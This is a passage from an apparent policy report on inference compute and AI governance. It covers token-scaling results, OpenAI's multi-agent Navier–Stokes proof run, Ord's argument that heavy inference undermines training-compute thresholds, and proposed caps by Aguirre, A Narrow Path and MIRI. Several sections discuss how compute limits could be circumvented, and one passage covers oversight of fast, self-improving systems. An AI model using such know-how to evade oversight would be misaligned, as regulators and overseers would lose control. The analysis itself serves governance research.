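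Tasks vary considerably around the trend, so two that take a person equally long can need very different budgets. Human time is also an imperfect measure of difficulty, and AISI has tested the trend only for hacking and software tasks. Newer models may also need fewer tokens for the same work.

As a rough guide, AISI says an agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour's work and billions for a week's. These figures rise more steeply than the exponent it reports implies. If a one-minute task takes 5,000 tokens, then with an exponent of 1, an hour's work would take 300,000 tokens and a 40-hour week 12 million. The exponent would need to be about 1.6 for the week's work to take a billion tokens.

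The fitted exponent may be too low. Agents that run out of tokens on a long task fail it, so the tasks that need the most tokens drop out of the data, and those that remain make long tasks appear to need fewer tokens than they do. The rough guide may also describe typical runs, while the fit uses the runs that took the fewest tokens. AISI has not yet published the full analysis, which should help explain the difference.

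The Last Ones falls between the two estimates, at 30 million tokens for 20 hours of expert work, or 1.5 million per hour. At that rate, a 40-hour week would take 60 million tokens. Setting a token limit that permits a week's work would require knowing whether such work takes tens of millions of tokens or billions.

### A billion tokens on one program

MirrorCode, a test from the research group Epoch AI, requires models to rebuild existing programs from scratch. AISI reports that a recent model used up to a billion tokens on the test and made progress that earlier models could not on work that would have taken a human engineer weeks.

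If "weeks" means three 40-hour weeks, a billion tokens is about 8 million per hour of human work, more than five times the rate for The Last Ones. That supports the view that very long tasks use more tokens per hour of human work, though one maximum figure from a different kind of task can't establish it. Rebuilding a program also suits heavy token use, because an agent can presumably keep comparing its version's behavior with the original's and correcting the differences.

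The run needed little hardware, roughly a week on one A100 chip for a model with 100 billion active parameters. One person with access to such a model could afford to repeat it, and a large company could run thousands of such projects at once.

### The Navier–Stokes run

In September 2026, OpenAI used more than a hundred times as many tokens on a single mathematical problem. It concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether the speed of a fluid that starts in smooth motion could grow without limit in a finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute made this question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems in 2000. OpenAI's agents proved that the fluid's speed can grow this way when a smooth outside force acts on it.

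OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how they did it. On 1 September, researchers there heard a rumour that two Millennium problems had been solved. They had recently begun training a model much stronger than GPT-6 Astra, and they set it to work on all the open Millennium problems and a few others. The agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. OpenAI divided them into groups whose members could exchange messages, and gave different groups different versions of each problem. For Navier–Stokes, some groups tried to prove that the fluid always stays smooth, while others tried to prove that it doesn't.

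Early on, nearly 100 agents worked for about 50 hours and solved a related problem about the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity. This led OpenAI's researchers to judge Navier–Stokes the most promising of the larger problems. They moved agents to it from the other Millennium problems and gave them the Euler solution. They also used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group of agents and pass them to others. They switched to a further-trained version of the model when it became available partway through.

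The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents running at once. It finished on 5 September, about 88 hours after OpenAI launched the first agents. GPT-6 Astra then spent 17 hours turning the proof into a form that Lean, a proof assistant, could check.

OpenAI reports that its agents produced about 130 billion output tokens and exchanged 2.7 million messages in the work on Navier–Stokes. Across all the problems OpenAI attempted, the totals were about 300 billion output tokens and 4.9 million messages. These token counts exclude what the agents read, so they would be higher, perhaps much higher, under the AI Security Institute's way of counting.

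OpenAI's account gives no cost. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that executives put the cost of solving the problem in the "millions of dollars". The programmer Simon Willison calculated that the 300 billion output tokens used across every problem OpenAI attempted would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. At the same price, the 130 billion tokens for Navier–Stokes would cost $6.5 million, which is consistent with the executives' figure. But the agents ran on a stronger, unreleased model, and nobody outside OpenAI knows what it costs to run.

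The 10,000 agents averaged 13 million tokens each, out of a total of 130 billion. Many of the AI Security Institute's single runs had budgets of roughly that size, so very little about any one agent would have looked unusual. The agents wrote about 48,000 tokens for every message they sent, which suggests most of the effort went into each agent's own work rather than coordination.

Even this run used little compute compared with training a large model. If the model had 100 billion active parameters, generating 130 billion output tokens would take 2.6×10^22 FLOP, about one four-hundredth of the European Union's training compute threshold. OpenAI hasn't published the model's size, and the figure would be higher if the model were larger or if the estimate included processing input tokens.

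### How much came from better models

OpenAI's result doesn't show how much using 10,000 agents contributed to it. The company doesn't report trying GPT-6 Astra on the same budget, or the new model on a tenth of that budget. Its researchers also chose which problem to concentrate on and which ideas to pass between groups, and their judgement may have saved a lot of compute.

The Euler result suggests that the model itself mattered a great deal. It took 100 agents 50 hours, or 5,000 agent-hours. The winning group would have used 880,000 agent-hours if all 10,000 of its agents had worked the full 88 hours, but some joined late. If the true figure is close to 880,000, the same effort produced a major result with less than a hundredth of the winning group's agent-hours. OpenAI also used 170 billion output tokens on its other problems without reporting another Millennium solution, although it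 cut those attempts short.

Firmer evidence comes from cases in which a weaker model had a large budget and still failed. ARC Prize argued that no amount of extra compute would have brought GPT-4 to o3's score, but it didn't run the experiment. Results on ARC-AGI-3 come closer to such an experiment. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1.5% and exceeded ARC Prize's $10,000 limit for a test. GPT-6 Astra later scored 62.7% in the standard scaffold for $26,000. It spent at most 2.6 times as much as Opus 4.8, which can hardly explain a score about 40 times as high.

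ARC Prize listed two Anthropic models nine days apart. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 72.4% on ARC-AGI-3 and the smaller Haiku 5.5 scored 2.8%, although their scores on the original ARC puzzles were only 7.5 points apart. ARC Prize's list doesn't give their costs, so Haiku may also have used less compute.

The Last Ones provides a cleaner comparison, because the models had the same cap of 100 million tokens and nearly the same scaffold. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, stopped making progress well before the cap, apparently because it couldn't do the next steps however many tokens it used. Mythos Preview, released seven months later, also levelled off, but on average only after completing most of the attack. More tokens would probably not have closed the gap between the two models.

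McFadyen and colleagues compared newer and older models on individual tasks, counting a task as within a model's reach if the model solved it in at least two separate runs. Newer models had more tasks within reach on all six benchmarks in this part of the analysis, and on most of them the extra tasks were mainly hard ones. Newer models also solved the tasks within their reach more reliably, except on HealthBench. They used fewer output tokens per solved task on four benchmarks, including the capture-the-flag exercises, with no clear change on FrontierMath or Humanity's Last Exam. However, AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark.

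AISI's time horizons for hacking allow a rough estimate of the two effects side by side. They compare one recent model with the most capable models at the time of the study:

| | 2.5 million tokens | 50 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| One recent model | 40 minutes | 4 hours |
| Most capable models | 2 hours | 14 hours |

Raising the token budget twentyfold, from 2.5 million to 50 million, lengthened the horizon six or seven times. Using a better model lengthened it about three times at the small budget and three and a half times at the large one. The two gains multiply, so together they raised the horizon from 40 minutes to 14 hours. The extra compute made a larger difference than the better model. With 50 million tokens, the weaker model could handle tasks twice as long as the strongest models could with 2.5 million. These figures are approximate and apply only to narrow hacking exercises.

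## How far inference compute can replace training compute

In the AI Security Institute's hacking exercises, giving a model twenty times as many tokens improved performance more than replacing it with a stronger model. If that held for dangerous work in general, a threshold on training compute would no longer separate the systems that need oversight from those that don't. How far it holds depends on how much inference compute it takes to replace a given amount of training compute, and on the point at which adding more inference compute no longer makes up for less training.

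### Ord's argument

Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, argued that heavy inference threatens to break the whole approach of governing AI through training thresholds. The argument has four premises:

- Laws single out models by training compute because models with more of it have generally been more capable.
- Extra inference compute raises performance much as extra training does.
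- The gain can be large enough to lift a model from below a threshold to the level of models above it.
- A user needs to pay for the extra inference only on the few tasks that matter, and could multiply the compute for those by 100,000.

If all four are true, a model that the rules exempt can sometimes do what a regulated model does.

Ord suggests a rule of thumb for the size of the gain:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of extra inference

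Suppose each tenfold increase in inference compute is worth 0.7 orders of magnitude of training compute. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP and run with 10,000 times the usual inference compute then has the equivalent of 10^26.8 FLOP of training compute (24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8). Ord rounds this to 10^27, which is above both the EU's threshold and California's. The research Ord cites values a tenfold increase in inference at between 0.5 and 1 orders of magnitude of training, which gives a range of 10^26 to 10^28 FLOP for the same model.

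The rule assumes that the model can use the extra compute, and Ord concedes that many techniques stop improving results however much inference compute is added. He thought a GPT-4-level model would waste most of a 100,000-fold increase. He expected models to become able to use more compute before reaching a plateau, and pointed out that OpenAI's o3 had made use of 10,000 times as much as o1-mini. But those are different models, so the comparison doesn't show that either could make use of 10,000 times its own normal budget.

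Ord also doubted that regulators could fix the threshold by counting inference compute, because they would then be regulating uses of a model rather than the model itself. He suggested a second, lower threshold of perhaps 10^24 FLOP for models post-trained to benefit from heavy inference. Now that leading models routinely reason at length, this would lower the threshold for almost everyone.

By October 2025 Ord had softened the conclusion, writing that inference "complicates" training thresholds. Heavily trained models also benefit from inference, so the most capable systems will probably still be above the threshold. This reasoning works if the threshold is meant to identify the leading models. It works less well if the threshold is meant to clear every model below it as safe, because an attacker needs only a model that is good enough. Ord similarly argues that inference scaling increases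 the number of models worth stealing for someone with a few harmful tasks in mind.

### How much recent progress came from inference

A limit on inference can only reverse gains that depend on inference. Ord estimated the share of such gains for Anthropic's reasoning model Claude Sonnet 3.7 in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*. He assumed that Anthropic made the model by applying reinforcement learning to the October 2024 version of Sonnet 3.5.

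Sonnet 3.7's score rises in a roughly straight line with the logarithm of the number of tokens it uses. Ord extended that line back to the number of tokens the older model used. The gap at that point between the line and the older model's score is the gain from reinforcement learning without extra tokens, and the rise along the line from there is the gain from longer reasoning.

| Benchmark | Gain at equal tokens (points) | Gain from longer reasoning (points) | Share from longer reasoning |
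|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (competition problems) | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (competition problems) | 4 | 45 | 92% |

On the first benchmark, the longest reasoning took about 30 times as many tokens as the older model's answers.

These figures come from one pair of models at one company. The straight line also can't be right near 0% or 100%, although Ord found that a curve that flattens at both ends still gave inference the larger share. The split is also partly a matter of definition, because the older model presumably could not have made good use of 30 times the tokens without the reinforcement learning that teaches a model to do so. Removing that training would eliminate all 34 points gained on MATH. Capping tokens at the older model's count would eliminate 28, which is the relevant number for judging a limit.

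In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) used a much wider set of models, with prices from April 2024 to November 2025. They measured how fast benchmark scores rose over time, then did so again with the cost of running the benchmark held constant. Among the models with the best performance for their price, holding cost constant reduced the measured rate of progress by about half on GPQA Diamond, but by only about 15% on OTIS Mock AIME.

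Ord attributes 92% of the gain on OTIS Mock AIME to longer reasoning, while Gundlach and colleagues associate about 15% of the progress on the same benchmark with higher spending. Both can be right, because Ord looked at the single step in which one company switched on long reasoning, whereas Gundlach and colleagues followed many models over a year and a half, during which later models reached the same scores for less money. When Gundlach and colleagues looked at the seven models that set GPQA records, holding cost constant made no difference to the trend, probably because seven models are too few to separate the effect of cost from the effect of time.

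Researchers also disagree about whether training can regain some of its share. Ord has estimated that reinforcement learning needs 10,000 times more compute to match the gain from 100 times more inference. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) agrees that inference is often the cheaper route on tasks a model can already solve, but gives the 10,000 figure little weight because Ord derived it mainly from the slopes in an OpenAI chart with few points and no numbers on its horizontal axes. In a separate study at much smaller scale, a better reinforcement learning algorithm more than doubled the slope.

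### Curves of equal capability

On a chart of training compute against inference compute, a curve of equal capability joins all the combinations that produce the same performance. Along the middle of the curve, a developer can replace some training compute with inference compute, or the reverse. At each end the curve bends until it runs parallel to an axis, so it looks roughly like an L. More inference compute adds nothing at one end, while at the other, more training compute adds little unless inference compute also increases.

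In 2023 Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson estimated how steep the middle stretch is, from techniques such as repeated sampling, written-out reasoning and search. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* quotes their rule of thumb that each technique can save about one order of magnitude of either training or inference compute, in exchange for an increase of somewhat more than one order of magnitude in the other. Later writers usually estimate that saving one order of magnitude of training compute takes one to two orders of magnitude more inference compute. Ord's factor of 0.7 corresponds to 1.4 orders (1/0.7), and the figure for AlphaCode, a system that wrote many candidate programs and filtered them, was 1.5.

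Villalobos and Atkinson expected combinations of techniques to save at most two or three orders of magnitude of training compute, because the savings from techniques that work in similar ways don't add up. Ord's example requires the maximum, since it has a model trained with 10^24 FLOP perform like one trained with 10^27. On easily checked tasks, it takes about two orders of magnitude of inference compute to replace one of training compute. At that rate, the 10,000-fold increase in Ord's example would only make the model perform like one trained with 10^26 FLOP, which is above the EU's threshold but only just reaches California's.

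Some improvements made after training require no extra inference compute, so a limit on inference compute would not prevent them. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* surveyed techniques such as teaching a model to use tools, and expressed each gain as the increase in training compute that would have had the same effect. Typical gains were equivalent to increasing training compute 5 to 30 times. The one-time compute needed to apply a technique was always below 10% of that used in pre-training, and often below 0.1%. Inference compute rose by a factor of up to about 100 in some cases, but in most it did not change.

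All these estimates take the trained model as given, but a developer who plans to use heavy inference can also train for it. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, worked out how. For a model with N parameters, D training tokens and k attempts at each question, they wrote the two budgets as

training: 6ND  inference: 2Nk

The inference budget here is compute per token position, summed over the attempts. A budget of 140 billion FLOP covers one attempt by a model with 70 billion parameters, or 70 attempts by a model with one billion, though each of the small model's attempts is weaker. Roberts and colleagues fitted this trade-off to 106 models and found that the best choice was a much smaller model, trained on far more text, than the standard recipe of 20 tokens per parameter suggests. The models they trained this way beat the standard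 ones at the same inference budget, and still did so after fine-tuning.

Two models with identical training compute, on the same side of any legal threshold, can therefore gain very different amounts from heavy inference. The experiments used models with fewer than a billion parameters on fairly easy tasks, and counted a question as solved if any attempt was correct. This scoring favours small models, which depend more on a good checker. *FLOP-Efficient Training* (Amer, Dialameh and colleagues, 2026) shows how much. A one-billion-parameter model, tested partway through its training, got at least one of eight attempts right on 11.0% of school maths problems. A fully trained model with 6.9 billion parameters solved 2.8% in one attempt. The smaller model had used 8% as much training compute, and its eight attempts used only about 16% more compute than the larger model's single attempt.

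Amer and colleagues also asked when it pays to stop training early and make up the difference with inference. Let r be the fraction of the full training compute that the developer spends, and λ the factor by which each answer then becomes more expensive. With the usual 6 FLOP per parameter for a training token and 2 for an inference token, total compute stays below that of the fully trained model as long as

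tokens served < 3(1 − r)/(λ − 1) × training tokens

where "tokens served" means the tokens that users would have needed from the fully trained model. (Amer and colleagues have 6 in place of 3, because they assume a training token costs six times as much as an inference token.) In their most favourable result, a small model with eight attempts per coding problem matched its fully trained version after 8% of the training. With r = 0.08 and λ = 8, the bound is about 0.4 tokens served for every training token. A company with millions of users would soon pass that and lose money on the exchange. Someone with a handful of important tasks never would, which supports Ord's premise about who would use heavy inference.

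### The exchange rate in released models

Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, looked for the same trade-off in models that people use. The work came out of a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has proposed an international agreement based on training thresholds. The scores and token counts came from Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks models, and most of the training-compute figures were Epoch AI's estimates. Ruiloba Portilla sorted the runs on four benchmarks into eight bands by tokens used and averaged the ten best scores in each band.

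In every half-year period, scores rose as models used more tokens, then flattened. Models with more training compute scored higher at any token budget. From one period to the next, scores at a given number of tokens rose, and on most benchmarks the best score took more tokens to reach. The gain from each tenfold increase in tokens showed no steady trend. If scores keep flattening at higher token counts each period, a limit that barely reduces performance this year could reduce it noticeably next year.

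The plateaus are less certain than they look, because each band contains different models. If the models that write the most are less efficient, the average will flatten even if every model would still improve with more tokens. The data also leave out repeated sampling with a checker, as Ruiloba Portilla acknowledges, and this method produces the largest known gains.

Ruiloba Portilla concludes that cutting training compute by one order of magnitude requires about 1.4 orders of magnitude more inference compute, in line with Villalobos and Atkinson. The figure is based on scoring 70% on GPQA Diamond, which took 111,300 tokens for models trained with about 10^25 FLOP and 1.6 million for models trained with about 10^24 FLOP. But the ratio of those token counts is 14.4, or 1.16 orders of magnitude. A figure of 1.4 would require 2.8 million tokens for the second group. The two groups may not be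 exactly a factor of ten apart, since each covers a threefold range of training compute, and a somewhat smaller gap would bring the rate back to 1.4. The published explanation doesn't include such an adjustment.

A model trained with less compute is also usually smaller, so it uses fewer FLOP per token. If both groups had balanced model size and training data in the standard way, the smaller models would use about a third as much compute per token (the square root of a tenth). The 14.4-fold increase in tokens would then be only a 4.5-fold increase in FLOP, or 0.66 orders of magnitude.

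Real models don't always follow that rule. Ruiloba Portilla's other comparison is between gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released together. The larger model took about nine times the training compute, but it uses only 1.4 times as much compute per token because it has 5.1 billion active parameters to the smaller one's 3.6 billion. Correcting for this makes the increase in inference FLOP about tenfold, so one order of magnitude of inference replaces one of training. With either correction, inference is a better substitute for training than the published figure of 1.4 implies, at least on this benchmark and at this score.

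The two gpt-oss models also show how much the trade-off depends on the task. The larger model scored higher on every benchmark, but it didn't always gain more from extra tokens. On SciCode, a benchmark of scientific programming, it gained 5.15 times as much as the smaller one from the same proportional increase in tokens. On tau2-bench, which tests agents on customer-service tasks, the smaller model gained more. The exact ratios mean little because each model's gain was measured from just two settings, low and high reasoning effort. The larger model tended to gain more than the smaller one on harder benchmarks. This suggests that inference is a worse replacement for training on hard tasks, because a small model that gains little from extra tokens can't use them to make up for its lack of training. Ruiloba Portilla draws the opposite conclusion, that inference replaces training best on hard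 tasks.

### When inference becomes training

A developer can also use inference compute before release. It runs its best model at length on many problems, keeps the answers that pass a check, and trains the next model on them. That model can then produce answers of similar quality with much less reasoning. Ord describes this as amplification followed by distillation. A developer can repeat the cycle with each new model.

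DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go by training a network on the results of its own search. The network began with no knowledge of the game. In each round, it played 25,000 games against itself with the help of a search that called it thousands of times, and DeepMind then trained it to predict the moves that the search selected. After 40 days and 29 million games, the system reached a rating of 5,185 with search. Without search it still reached 3,055, which is professional level, because the network had learned much of what had once required search.

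It is unclear whether language models can improve as much this way as Go programs did, which had an exact score for every game. Ord warned in October 2025 that distillation might stall quickly, and that no company was known to have made the full cycle work. Developers do routinely use single steps of it. Epoch AI describes how they train small models to imitate the reasoning of large ones, and Ord cites reports that OpenAI used many runs of o1 to train o3. Ruiloba Portilla notes that models are shrinking by almost half each year relative to the standard recipe, which makes training data cheaper to generate. The shrinking is weak evidence that companies are using the cycle, since a company that only wanted to serve customers cheaply would also shrink its models.

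A limit that applied only to deployed models would not cover the inference a developer runs to train its next model. Suppose a developer lets a model with 100 billion active parameters spend a billion tokens on each of 10,000 problems. This takes 2×10^24 FLOP in total, a fifth of the EU's threshold. If the next model learns enough from the results to solve similar problems with 10 million tokens each, its users can solve them under a limit of 100 million tokens per task, even though the earlier model needed ten times that limit.

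The AI Act counts such data generation as training compute. But as Ord points out, its duties for these models begin only when a company places the model on the EU market. A developer could go through several cycles and use the results internally before anyone outside the company knew how capable the model had become. To prevent that, a limit on inference would have to cover the developer's own use too.

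### How efficiency gains weaken a fixed limit

The compute needed for a given result keeps falling, so agents can do more each year under a fixed limit. Published estimates of how fast it falls vary widely, mostly because they measure different things. Epoch AI tracked the price per token of the cheapest model that reached a given score. Ruiloba Portilla multiplied prices by token counts to get the cost of running a whole set of benchmarks.

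| Estimate | What falls, at constant performance | Factor per year |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, earlier estimate | Price per token | 9 to 900 |
| Ruiloba Portilla | Price of running a collection of benchmarks | 73 (median) |
| Epoch AI, February 2026 | Cost of reaching a given capability | 5 to 10 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Price of running one benchmark | 5 to 10 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, adjusted | The same, without cheaper hardware and stronger competition | 3 |

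The highest estimates are the least reliable. A price per token ignores that reasoning models write many more tokens, and Epoch AI now says that its earlier estimate is also unusually likely to be skewed by models tuned for benchmarks. Ruiloba Portilla's median of 73 is also sensitive to the choice of method. Weighting the same trends by their statistical precision gives 32,000, and leaving out one performance level that the expensive o1 distorts gives 27.

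The last row matters most for a limit set in FLOP. Prices can fall because chips get cheaper or providers accept lower profits, but neither lets anyone do more with the same number of operations. To remove the effect of profits, Gundlach and colleagues looked only at open-weight models, which sell close to cost because any provider can run them. The prices of these models fell about 4.6-fold a year, or roughly 3-fold after dividing by hardware improvement of about 30% a year. Even 3-fold may be too high for FLOP, because better software can keep chips busier without reducing the number of operations they perform. But prices fell much faster for high scores than for low ones, by 31-fold a year in the top group on GPQA Diamond, and a limit would matter most for the strongest models.

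A limit in tokens would weaken at a different speed from a limit in FLOP. In an example from Epoch AI, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score 27% on FrontierMath in April 2025, and GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million that December. Token use fell 8.6-fold in eight months, but the cost fell only about threefold because each GPT-5.2 token was more expensive. If the higher price reflects a larger model, a token limit would have loosened almost three times as much as a FLOP limit.

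The table assumes a limit of 2×10^20 FLOP per task, which is enough for a billion tokens from a model with 100 billion active parameters. It shows how much compute would be needed today to match what that limit would allow later. The last column shows how long it would take before a project as large as OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run, which used 130 times as many tokens, would fit under the limit.

| Efficiency gain per year | Worth after one year | Worth after two years | Navier–Stokes run fits after |
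|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 6×10^20 FLOP | 1.8×10^21 FLOP | 4.4 years |
| 10× | 2×10^21 FLOP | 2×10^22 FLOP | 2.1 years |
| 73× | 1.5×10^22 FLOP | 1.1×10^24 FLOP | 1.1 years |

The bottom row exaggerates the pace of change because it treats a fall in price as a fall in FLOP. The top row may understate it for the tasks that worry regulators. If the time horizon on hacking tasks keeps doubling every 4.7 months, as it has in the AI Security Institute's tests, a fixed token limit that now allows tasks that take an expert two hours would allow tasks of about 12 hours after one year and nearly 70 after two.

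The compute needed for a given level of performance may fall more slowly in future. Epoch AI expects that below some size a model can't be a good general agent, however well its developer trains it, and finds that heavily distilled models tend to be brittle. Gundlach and colleagues also found that the cost of running the best available model rose 3- to 18-fold a year. A fixed limit could therefore hold back each new capability until models needed less compute to provide it. Even if compute needs at constant performance fell only threefold a year, a regulator would have to cut the limit to about 7×10^19 FLOP after one year and 2×10^19 after two to keep it equally strict.

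## Proposals to limit the compute used to run AI

No law yet limits how much compute anyone may use to run a model. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compared the AI Act, the revoked American order and Britain's emerging code for frontier AI, and found that none imposes a duty on inference. Researchers and campaigners have proposed several limits. These differ mainly in what they apply to, which largely determines how easily a big project can stay within them.

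### What a limit can apply to

Suppose an agent needs a billion tokens to finish a task. The table lists five kinds of limit, with invented numbers, and how the operator could finish the task despite each one.

| The limit applies to | Example | How the task could still go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| A single call to the model | 100,000 tokens per call | Make 10,000 calls |
| A task | 100 million tokens towards one goal | Present it as ten separate tasks |
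| A rate | A million tokens a minute | Wait about 17 hours |
| An account over a period | 100 million tokens a month | Use ten accounts |
| A company's compute as a whole | At most 15% for its own AI research | Nothing needed, since one task barely affects the total |

Companies already use some of these limits for billing, preventing abuse and sharing out capacity. According to Ansari, Anthropic's first customer tier allows 30,000 input tokens a minute and its fourth up to 10 million. Feeding a billion tokens to a model therefore takes 23 days on the first tier and 100 minutes on the fourth. OpenAI also limits tokens per day. Ansari thinks regulators could have such quotas lowered without anyone building new infrastructure. But each quota applies to one account, so a user with several accounts gets several quotas.

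Nobody appears to have proposed a per-task limit that specifies both a number and a rule for what belongs to the task. Ansari catalogued twenty ways to govern inference, from logging requests to switching off a running system, and a per-task limit isn't among them. This is probably because a provider's billing records show each call, its time and the account that made it, but not where one task ends and the next begins.

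### Aguirre's two caps

The closest thing to a per-task limit is part of a much larger plan. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, argues that governments should prohibit superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and proposes two hard caps to help prevent it:

- 10^27 FLOP for all the compute behind any AI output
- 10^20 FLOP/s for the rate at which an AI system runs

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from advanced technology, proposes two caps on compute. Any system over either cap would be illegal until an international agreement raised that cap. Developers would also have to report the training and running compute of any model that used more than 10^25 FLOP in training or runs at more than 10^18 FLOP/s. At first they could submit good-faith estimates every quarter. Later, each output would carry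 a cryptographically certified record of the compute behind it.

Aguirre proposes that developers of highly capable, general and autonomous AI be liable for any harm it causes, even if nobody can show that they were at fault. A developer could avoid this stricter liability by showing that its system stayed under a lower compute threshold, set at no more than a tenth of the caps.

The first cap is meant to keep AI from becoming too powerful, and the second to keep it from operating too fast. Aguirre worries about systems that think hundreds of times faster than people and improve themselves before anyone can step in. The argument for limiting compute in particular is that rival countries would need to check each other's compliance, so the rule must leave little room for interpretation. Software is easy to copy and move across borders, but the chips that run advanced AI are expensive and come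 from a handful of companies, which could build controls into them.

Aguirre acknowledges that unless the caps were quite low, they probably wouldn't prevent AI that matches human experts in most fields, so the plan relies on liability and licensing to prevent it. Better algorithms would also make the caps less effective. Aguirre cites an estimate that the compute needed for image recognition at a given level of performance fell by a factor of 2.5 each year, and concedes that a limit would not stay useful for very long at that pace. An international agency could lower the caps to compensate.

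Aguirre set the first cap above the training compute of any system that existed in March 2025. The cap is still loose, since it is at least ten times the compute used to train most of Anthropic's 2026 models.

The first cap is an even looser limit on inference, because it counts the compute for training and running a model together. If a model with 100 billion active parameters took 10^26 FLOP to train, 9×10^26 FLOP would remain for running it, enough for 4.5 quadrillion tokens, or about 35,000 projects the size of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run. In practice the cap would restrict only training, and Aguirre describes it as a training limit in an example of how to implement it. To turn it into a per-task limit, a regulator would have to exclude training compute and lower the number by several orders of magnitude.

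The total includes the compute for generating synthetic training data, which the EU also counts, and usefully adds the compute used to train the model that generated the data. The total for a small model that learned from a large one would therefore include the large one's training compute.

Aguirre's essay gives no separate reason for choosing 10^20 FLOP/s. A system running at that rate would reach 10^27 FLOP in 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days, and the two reporting thresholds have the same ratio. Aguirre notes that both pairs of numbers correspond to a cluster of chips running for several months. The rate cap therefore seems to be based more on the size of a cluster that could train a model at the 10^27 FLOP limit in several months than on a judgement about how fast an AI system can safely run.

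### Testing the rate cap on the Navier–Stokes run

About 10,000 agents worked at once in the group that solved the Navier–Stokes problem. Suppose that each wrote 100 tokens a second on a model with 100 billion active parameters, so that every token took 2×10^11 FLOP. Their combined rate would have been

10,000 × 100 × 2×10^11 = 2×10^17 FLOP/s

This is 500 times below Aguirre's cap. Over 88 hours, or 316,800 seconds, it adds up to about 6×10^22 FLOP.

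OpenAI's figure of 130 billion output tokens can replace the assumed writing speed. It averages about 410,000 tokens a second over 88 hours, or 41 tokens a second per agent. This lowers the estimated average compute rate to 8×10^16 FLOP/s, about 1/1,200 of the cap, and the total to 2.6×10^22 FLOP. The peak rate must have been higher than the average because some agents joined late.

The model's size is unknown, but at the average rate it would have needed about 120 trillion active parameters to reach the cap, which is implausibly large.

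The more serious omission is the text that the agents read. Each time an agent calls the model, the model may have to process the whole conversation so far, unless the provider has stored the earlier results. A pessimistic assumption is that nothing was stored and that the model read 100,000 tokens and wrote 500 in each call, or 200 input tokens for every output token. The average rate would then be about 1.6×10^19 FLOP/s, still six times below the cap. With the original assumption of 100 tokens a second, it would be 4×10^19 FLOP/s, or 2.5 times below the cap.

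If only output tokens are counted, the cap would allow five million agents to write 100 tokens a second each. Ord cites an estimate by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that the chips used to train a frontier model could then run "millions" of copies of it. A developer could therefore use roughly a whole training cluster on one problem without exceeding the cap.

A lower rate cap would restrict more projects, but it would only slow them down. At a tenth of its actual speed, the Navier–Stokes run would have taken about 37 days, assuming the agents needed the same number of tokens. That delay is useful for Aguirre's purpose because it gives people more time to notice what a system is doing and stop it. It is much less useful against someone who wants to find a flaw in software and can wait a month.

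### Stricter thresholds in two other plans

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares the thresholds in several proposed international agreements. One of these, *A Narrow Path* by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, would regulate computing from 10^17 FLOP/s and set a strict limit of 10^19 FLOP/s. Aguirre describes *A Narrow Path* as a more centralised plan, in which a single international body would control all frontier AI development. Aguirre endorses it too, but expects it to need even more political will.

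The draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) limits training to 10^24 FLOP and post-training to 10^23 FLOP, with monitoring from 10^22 FLOP. It also requires monitoring of chip clusters equivalent to 16 or more Nvidia H100s, but it does not cap FLOP/s.

The table compares these thresholds using Aguirre's rough conversion of 1,000 H100s to 10^18 FLOP/s. The last column shows how long hardware at each threshold would take to perform the 2.6×10^22 FLOP estimated for the Navier–Stokes output.

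| Threshold | FLOP/s | H100s | Time for the Navier–Stokes output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aguirre, cap | 10^20 | 100,000 | 4 minutes |
| *A Narrow Path*, strict limit | 10^19 | 10,000 | 43 minutes |
| Aguirre, reporting | 10^18 | 1,000 | 7 hours |
| *A Narrow Path*, regulation | 10^17 | 100 | 3 days |
| MIRI draft, monitoring | 1.6×10^16 | 16 | 19 days |

These times assume that all chips run at their theoretical top speed and that the work divides perfectly among them. Real runs would take several times longer, and the agents would also need time to read.

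The Navier–Stokes run averages 8×10^16 FLOP/s for output, just below the lower threshold of 10^17 in *A Narrow Path*, and the compute for the agents' reading would probably push it over. The plan's regulations would then apply, but the run would probably stay below the strict limit unless the model had to reread most of its text on every call.

MIRI's draft would instead cap training at 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the EU threshold, to keep models small enough that how people use them matters less. But heavy inference could recover some of the lost capability, as in Ord's example, which also starts from a model trained with 10^24 FLOP. Inspectors at a monitored site might notice such heavy inference, but the draft sets no inference limit for them to enforce.

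Under MIRI's draft, a cluster of 15 H100s would be just too small for monitoring. At top speed, it could generate a billion tokens from a model with 100 billion active parameters in under four hours. The draft would make it hard to train a powerful model in secret, but anyone who already had one could do a lot with it on a few unmonitored chips.

### Flagging unusually heavy use

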